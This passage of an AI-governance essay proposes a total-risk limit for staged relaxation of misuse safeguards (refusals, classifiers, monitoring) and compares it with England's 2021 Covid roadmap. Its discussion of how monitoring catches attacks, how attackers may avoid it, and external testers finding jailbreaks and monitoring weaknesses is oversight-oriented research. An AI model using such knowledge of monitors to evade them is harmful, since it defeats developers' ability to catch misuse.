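The study considers two explanations from research on organizations. The first is structural secrecy, Vaughan's idea from her work on the Challenger launch that nobody in a specialized organization sees all the small deviations together. That could explain why changelogs leave out so much, but not why they leave out weakenings more often. The second is that organizations display their commitments to outsiders and say less about loosening them. The study doesn't claim that anyone hid a change deliberately, and the people who write changelogs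 may just be more interested in what they have added.

The percentages are less certain than they look, because one researcher designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and all the independent checks used Claude models. Two of these models agreed only moderately with the final judgments about whether a developer had announced a change. They scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was fully or only partially announced, and the models' strict rates on the same sample were 52% and 55%, close to the study's 58%.

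A redline, which marks changes against the old text, solves most of the problem. Anthropic publishes one for many of its revisions, although not for version 3.0. The redline from 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted two of them under the strict measure. Developers don't have to publish redlines, and they can also replace a file without changing its version number. Meta did this in March 2025, when it narrowed its framework from covering models that match or exceed the most capable ones available to covering only those that exceed them.

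## Using a total-risk limit to govern staged loosening

A developer can also set a numerical limit on total risk in advance and check every relaxation against it. The procedure described here is a proposal. Regulators, epidemic modellers and safety-case researchers already use or recommend most of its parts, but no large AI developer appears to have published a policy that combines them.

### The parts of the procedure

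Before the first relaxation, the developer lists the safeguards it meant to have at launch, with their settings, and estimates the risk of deploying with them. This risk estimate is the fixed baseline. It needs both a best estimate and an upper estimate that the true risk should have no more than a 5% chance of exceeding.

The developer then sets a limit on the upper estimate of total risk. Tests can't determine this limit, because it depends on how much harm is worth accepting. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, argue that under the EU's AI Act, a company's safety engineers or managers shouldn't set the limit alone, and that the decision should involve finding out what society accepts. Older industries can sometimes use a threshold from a technical standard that lawmakers have approved. General-purpose AI has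 no such standard, so for now a developer would have to choose its own limit and publish its reasons. If its policy uses only labels such as "low", it also has to convert them into numbers, an early step in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

For every relaxation, the developer records what changed and for whom, how much the change multiplies the risk (as a range), which other safeguards the approval relied on, and how quickly staff could undo the change. A temporary relaxation also gets an end date, after which the safeguard returns unless somebody renews the approval. Tightened safeguards and accidental gaps belong in the same record.

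Before each step, the developer recalculates the total risk with all the safeguards it plans to run. It tests those safeguards together, and the launch safeguards, against the same current attacks, then multiplies the launch risk by the ratio between the two results. It also updates its estimates of the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

Recomputing total risk for every small change would be too slow. The developer could approve changes that each add less than about 2% after a quick test, as long as together they add less than 10% since the last full recomputation. Four changes of 2% compound to 8.2%. A fifth would bring the rise to 10.4%, so it would have to wait for a full recomputation. Larger changes that affect the same safeguard, the same customers or the same route to the model count as one change, because their effects are likely to interact.

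Before each step, the developer chooses a rollback trigger, the measured level of risk at which it must restore the safeguard. After the step, it waits long enough to see the effects. The trigger has to be lower than the limit because risk can keep rising while staff respond. If the developer needs a month to act, as in the example safety case, and risk could rise by 20% in that time, the trigger for a limit of 100 should be about 83.

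The last part is a rule for moving the baseline. The developer may correct its estimate of the launch risk at any time, in either direction, but must then recalculate every total. Replacing the launch state with a later one should be much rarer. It may be necessary when a new model differs so much that the launch tests no longer apply. The developer then does a full assessment of the new deployment and keeps the old limit. Otherwise the limit would rise each time the baseline moved to a riskier state. Suppose the upper estimate at launch is 25, the limit is four times that, or 100, and relaxations have used all of it. If the developer declares the current state to be the new baseline and recalculates the limit from it, the limit rises to 400.

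### Three relaxations under a limit of 100

In the example with 1,000 attempts a year, 5 succeed at launch. Suppose the developer can't rule out 5,000 attempts, so its upper estimate is 25 successes, and it sets the limit at 100.

Removing monitoring multiplies the risk by 4, which raises the upper estimate from 25 to 100, just within the limit. Loosening the classifier as well would make the risk 12 times the launch level and raise the upper estimate to 300, so the developer has to refuse that step.

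Now suppose a review of stored conversations shows at most 1,600 attempts a year. The upper estimate for the launch falls to 8, and the second step passes with a total of 96. Loosening refusals too would multiply the launch risk by 24, giving 192, so the third step fails.

The review could also raise the risk estimates. If there may be as many as 10,000 attempts, the upper estimate is 50 for the launch and 200 for the deployment without monitoring. The developer then has to restore monitoring, even though the safeguards have not changed since the approval.

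A step that only just fits is also fragile because the fourfold increase is itself an estimate. If the increase could be fivefold, multiplying the two upper estimates gives 125, which is too pessimistic. If the two errors are independent and lognormally distributed, the upper estimate of the total is about 102, slightly over the limit. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the baseline.

### Order and pace

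Removing monitoring first is a poor choice because the developer loses its best way to see what happens next. The table gives the upper estimate of total risk for every combination of the three relaxations.

| Relaxations in force | Multiple of launch risk | If launch is 8 | If launch is 25 | If launch is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser refusals | 2 | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| Looser classifier | 3 | 24 | 75 | 150 |
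| No monitoring | 4 | 32 | 100 | 200 |
| Looser refusals and classifier | 6 | 48 | 150 | 300 |
| No monitoring, looser refusals | 8 | 64 | 200 | 400 |
| No monitoring, looser classifier | 12 | 96 | 300 | 600 |
| All three | 24 | 192 | 600 | 1,200 |

With an upper estimate of 25 at launch, the developer can make any one relaxation without exceeding the total-risk limit, but no two together. With an estimate of 8, it can make any two, and the pair that leaves monitoring in place uses only about half of the limit. A developer that had relaxed refusals first would also have stayed within the limit if the figure had turned out to be 50.

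Loosening the classifier first also gives the developer more information about how many attempts there are. Under the launch safeguards, 20 of the 1,000 attempts a year get past the refusals and the classifier, and monitoring stops 15 of those. With the looser classifier, 60 reach monitoring and it stops 45. Suppose it stops 11 in the next three months, about as many as expected. The developer can then be 95% confident that there are no more than roughly 1,600 attempts a year, which lowers the upper estimate for the launch safeguards to about 8 successful attacks a year. Three months under the launch safeguards would have produced only about 4 stopped attacks and an upper estimate of about 12. These estimates assume that the developer knows the pass-through rates. But the looser classifier also lets through two or three more successful attacks during those months, or about a dozen more if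 there are really 5,000 attempts a year.

The same count can serve as a rollback trigger. With the looser classifier, the limit of 100 successes a year corresponds to an average of 25 stopped attacks a month. Monthly counts vary by chance, and a count of 17 would still be compatible with that average, so the developer should restore the previous classifier if the count reaches 17. This trigger can also fire when the risk is below the limit. With 5,000 attempts a year, the true total is 75 successes, but the count would still reach 17 in about two months out of three. Counting over a longer period reduces these false alarms but delays the response when the limit really is being exceeded. A low count doesn't prove safety either, since attackers may have learned to avoid monitoring.

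The waiting period depends on how fast such indicators respond. A new test with harmful prompts takes days, but attackers may need weeks to discover that certain accounts have exemptions and start buying those accounts. The developer should make one change at a time when it needs to tell the effects of different changes apart. If it loosens refusals and the classifier in the same week and the number of stopped attacks rises tenfold instead of the expected sixfold, it won't know which estimate was wrong. Changes to separate products with separate customers can go ahead together.

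Relaxations that are easy to undo should come early. Staff can lower a classifier's threshold again within minutes, but withdrawing an exemption from customers who have built products around it is harder, and nobody can recover logs that the company never kept. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, is irreversible. According to *Staged release*, an online essay, OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in increasing size between February and November 2019. It couldn't take back a version once it was published, but it could still have stopped before releasing the next.

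Today the term has no precise meaning, but it usually describes models that people can use without getting the weights. A company starts with few users or limited features and uses that period to find and fix problems. The essay's author doubts that this adds much if a company tests and monitors well, but thought no lab was yet doing all of that very well. The author tentatively recommends giving fuller access first to trusted users, or to a group of other users small enough for the company to watch closely.

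### When a new safeguard can offset a removed one

A new safeguard can bring a relaxation within the limit. If the upper estimate at launch is 8, all three relaxations together raise it to 192. Adding an identity check that stops half of the remaining attacks would lower the total to 96, which is low enough to allow the third relaxation. But the developer should use the low end of the check's estimated effect. If tests suggest that it stops between 30% and 60% of attacks, the developer should assume 30% and compare a total of 134 with the limit.

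The new safeguard also has to work against the same attackers and the same harm as the old one. An identity check, for example, only partly replaces monitoring. It stops people who can't prove who they are, but monitoring can also catch a thief who has taken over a verified customer's account.

Before removing the old safeguard, the developer should introduce the new one and wait to see whether it works outside the test. The approval then depends on the new safeguard, and the developer should note this in the record.

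### England's roadmap out of lockdown in 2021

England loosened its last Covid-19 lockdown in stages, with written tests and waiting periods. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), published that February, set out four steps.

| Step | Planned date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 29 March | Schools reopen, then small groups may meet outdoors |
| 2 | 12 April or later | Shops, hairdressers, gyms and outdoor restaurants reopen |
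| 3 | 17 May or later | Indoor restaurants and cinemas reopen, and small groups may meet indoors |
| 4 | 21 June or later | Remaining legal limits on social contact end |

Each step depended on four tests. Vaccination had to be going well, and the vaccines had to be reducing hospital admissions and deaths. There had to be no threat of infections putting unsustainable pressure on the National Health Service, and no new variants that fundamentally changed the risk. Steps were at least five weeks apart, with four weeks to collect and analyze data and one to give the public notice.

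These tests resemble a total-risk limit because they measured the state of the epidemic after all earlier easing. The first two checked that a new safeguard, vaccination, was replacing the old ones. But the government never gave a number for the hospital pressure it would accept.

The UK government reopened schools first because it considered closing them very harmful. It then favored outdoor activities, where the virus spreads much less. It also planned pilot events in spring and summer to learn how to make large crowds safer before Step 4.

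The government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, estimated the effects of whole sequences of steps. Its *Summary of modelling on scenario for easing restrictions* (2021) compared four sequences that differed in speed, and all four led to a substantial rise in modelled hospital admissions and deaths. Its *Summary of modelling on roadmap scenarios* (2021) explains that the group couldn't reliably model individual policies. Instead, the group started from transmission rates under different packages of restrictions the previous autumn and adjusted them for a more contagious variant. This avoided the error of estimating the effects of reopening shops, gyms and restaurants separately and adding them up.

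One sequence left only three weeks between the first two steps. The group called this risky, because the effect of the first step would probably not be clear before the second. The government's plan had five weeks between its main dates, but it allowed outdoor meetings only two weeks before Step 2. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 31 March, reported that R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, had risen from 0.6–0.8 to 0.8–1.0 since schools reopened. This estimate didn't yet capture the full effect of reopening schools or the effect of the outdoor meetings, and the government had to announce its decision on Step 2 within a week.

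The group repeated the exercise before each later step. On 5 May, SPI-M-O could see the effect of Step 2 and had become more optimistic, mainly because of evidence that vaccinated people were less likely to pass on the virus. Then the Delta variant spread. By 9 June, SPI-M-O put R at 1.2 to 1.4 and estimated that R was 40% to 80% higher for Delta than for the variant it was replacing. The predicted peak in hospital admissions varied by a factor of 5 across plausible assumptions about Delta's contagiousness, and by a factor of 3 across assumptions about vaccines. The group couldn't say with confidence whether taking Step 4 on 21 June would overwhelm hospitals. Its estimate of the effect of waiting varied much less. A four-week delay reduced the peak by a third to a half, and by a similar proportion whether the vaccines worked well or badly. Like the modellers, an AI developer usually knows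 the ratio between the risks of two options fairly well but hardly knows the level of either.

On 14 June, the government decided that the conditions for Step 4 had not been met and postponed it to 19 July. Cases were at about 8,000 a day and growing by 64% a week, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Vaccination programme accelerated as Step 4 is paused* (2021). People over 40 would get their second vaccine dose after 8 weeks instead of 12. The government did not restore any restrictions, and it relaxed a few, such as the limit of 30 guests at weddings.

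By 12 July there were more than 30,000 cases a day, but the government still decided to go ahead with reopening. In the UK government's *PM statement at coronavirus press conference* (2021), Boris Johnson, the prime minister, said that infections were in the middle of the range scientists had projected and deaths were at the lower end. He argued that waiting until September would mean reopening in colder weather. The decision may have been sound, since many more people had received two vaccine doses by then. But the test for hospitals had no numerical threshold, so an outsider couldn't check whether the test, which was not met in June, had been met by July.

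The plan also had weak provisions for reversing a step. Johnson wanted each step to be irreversible, and the June models included no return to social distancing after Step 4. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre in July advised having a plan ready in case a new wave grew quickly.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* contrasts the delay of 2021 with July 2020, when the government lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was high-risk. It concludes that all four UK governments had learned from earlier lockdowns by 2021, but that their approach in the second half of that year still carried some risk. If the vaccines had been less effective, or the later Omicron variant as severe as earlier ones, the consequences would have been "disastrous". A good outcome is therefore limited evidence for the procedure. AI developers would also have much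 worse data than these governments had, because sick people turn up in hospitals within weeks, while successful attackers try to stay hidden.

### What is already practice

| Part | Practice in other fields | Status in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Clean Air Act increments | Proposal |
| Total-risk limit | NRC limits on a plant's total risk | Some frameworks require an acceptable level of risk, but numerical limits are a proposal |
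| Record of relaxations | NRC tracking of plant changes | Developers announce some relaxations, but a complete record is a proposal |
| Joint recomputation | England's roadmap and NRC reviews of bundled changes | Anthropic rates its current risk periodically; doing so before each relaxation is a proposal |
| Grouping of related changes | NRC reviews of bundled changes | Proposal |
| Waiting period | Five weeks between steps in England | Companies release some models in stages, with no standard interval |
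| Rollback trigger | Rules for responding to worse-than-expected results | Clymer and colleagues describe one for a hypothetical developer |
| Rule for moving the baseline | Legally fixed baseline dates for clean air | Proposal |

### Objections to a total-risk limit

A limit of 100 successful attacks implies more precision than anyone has. thezvi makes a related complaint about Anthropic's August Risk Report, which defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected harm from all of a model's misaligned computations. He accepts the definition but doesn't know how to calculate the sum or what to do with it.

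The objection is decisive when the range is as wide as Anthropic's for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the developer then has to use a limit relative to launch. With a narrower range, the rule gives the developer a good reason to look for evidence, since cutting the upper estimate from 25 to 8 allowed a second relaxation. Without a number, the people who approve relaxations still judge total risk, but nobody else can examine their judgment.

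A team may also come to treat the limit as a target. If its upper estimate is 25 successful attacks and the limit is 100, it may see the difference as room to loosen safeguards further. Better evidence can make this worse. Suppose the best estimate for the launch stays at 5 while the upper estimate falls from 25 to 8. After the first relaxation, the best estimate of the total is 20 and the upper estimate is 100. After the second, the upper estimate is 96, but the best estimate has tripled to 60.

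Staying below the limit therefore isn't enough to justify a relaxation. The second step also needs benefits that outweigh 40 more successful attacks a year. The developer could also hold part of the allowance in reserve, for example by requiring outside approval for any total above 50. SPI-M-O's *Summary of modelling on easing restrictions* (2021) gave a practical reason for keeping a reserve in England, advising that easing from a lower level of infection would leave more room to respond if hospital admissions rose too fast.

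Rigid rules may discourage strict launches because, as thezvi points out, a company that can never make its rules more lenient will never make them strict. A limit set as a multiple of launch risk has this problem. If the total may be at most four times the launch risk, a developer that launches at 25 can go up to 100, while a more careless one that launches at 50 can go up to 200. Under a fixed limit of 100, the stricter developer has more room to loosen safeguards later. Developers can also state at launch which safeguards they expect to loosen.

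Sometimes the limit will have to change. thezvi accepts this in principle but wants a much higher bar for such changes, especially when a company changes a rule in response to a pending event. He expects that if a model technically crosses a risk threshold but seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. One remedy would be to apply a new limit only to relaxations that staff propose after the change.

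The most serious objection is probably that the company that wants a relaxation also estimates the baseline and runs the tests. Small differences in judgment can decide the result. The second relaxation passes at 96 if the upper estimate at launch is 8, but fails at 108 if that estimate is 9. Someone who doesn't benefit from the relaxation should therefore review any evidence that lowers the baseline.

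### Who could check the record

Checking that the record matches the running safeguards is mostly technical, and a team outside the product group could automate most of it. Checking the ratios requires people who can attack the system. According to thezvi, the UK's AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. He also reports that a METR employee who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, although none as severe as those the company already knew about.

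The baseline is harder to check because the evidence is in private logs. Reviewers would need access to them, or at least to counts they can verify. Separate estimates would help too. Several university groups modelled England's roadmap independently, and a developer could similarly ask two teams to each produce an upper estimate, then use the higher one until the teams resolve the difference.

A reviewer also needs a duty to act. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so. thezvi thinks it should at least do so next time. The proposed procedure would make a review compulsory after certain events, such as a change to the limit or a total above half the limit. In the EU, the AI Office would be a natural recipient of the record, since it already receives updates to companies' frameworks.

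Publishing the whole record would show attackers where a developer's safeguards are weakest, but the developer could still publish the date and type of each relaxation, the current total and the limit. The UK government published the modelling behind its roadmap so that the public could see the evidence. One chart in the June paper contained data that could identify patients, so the published version has a different chart illustrating a similar point.
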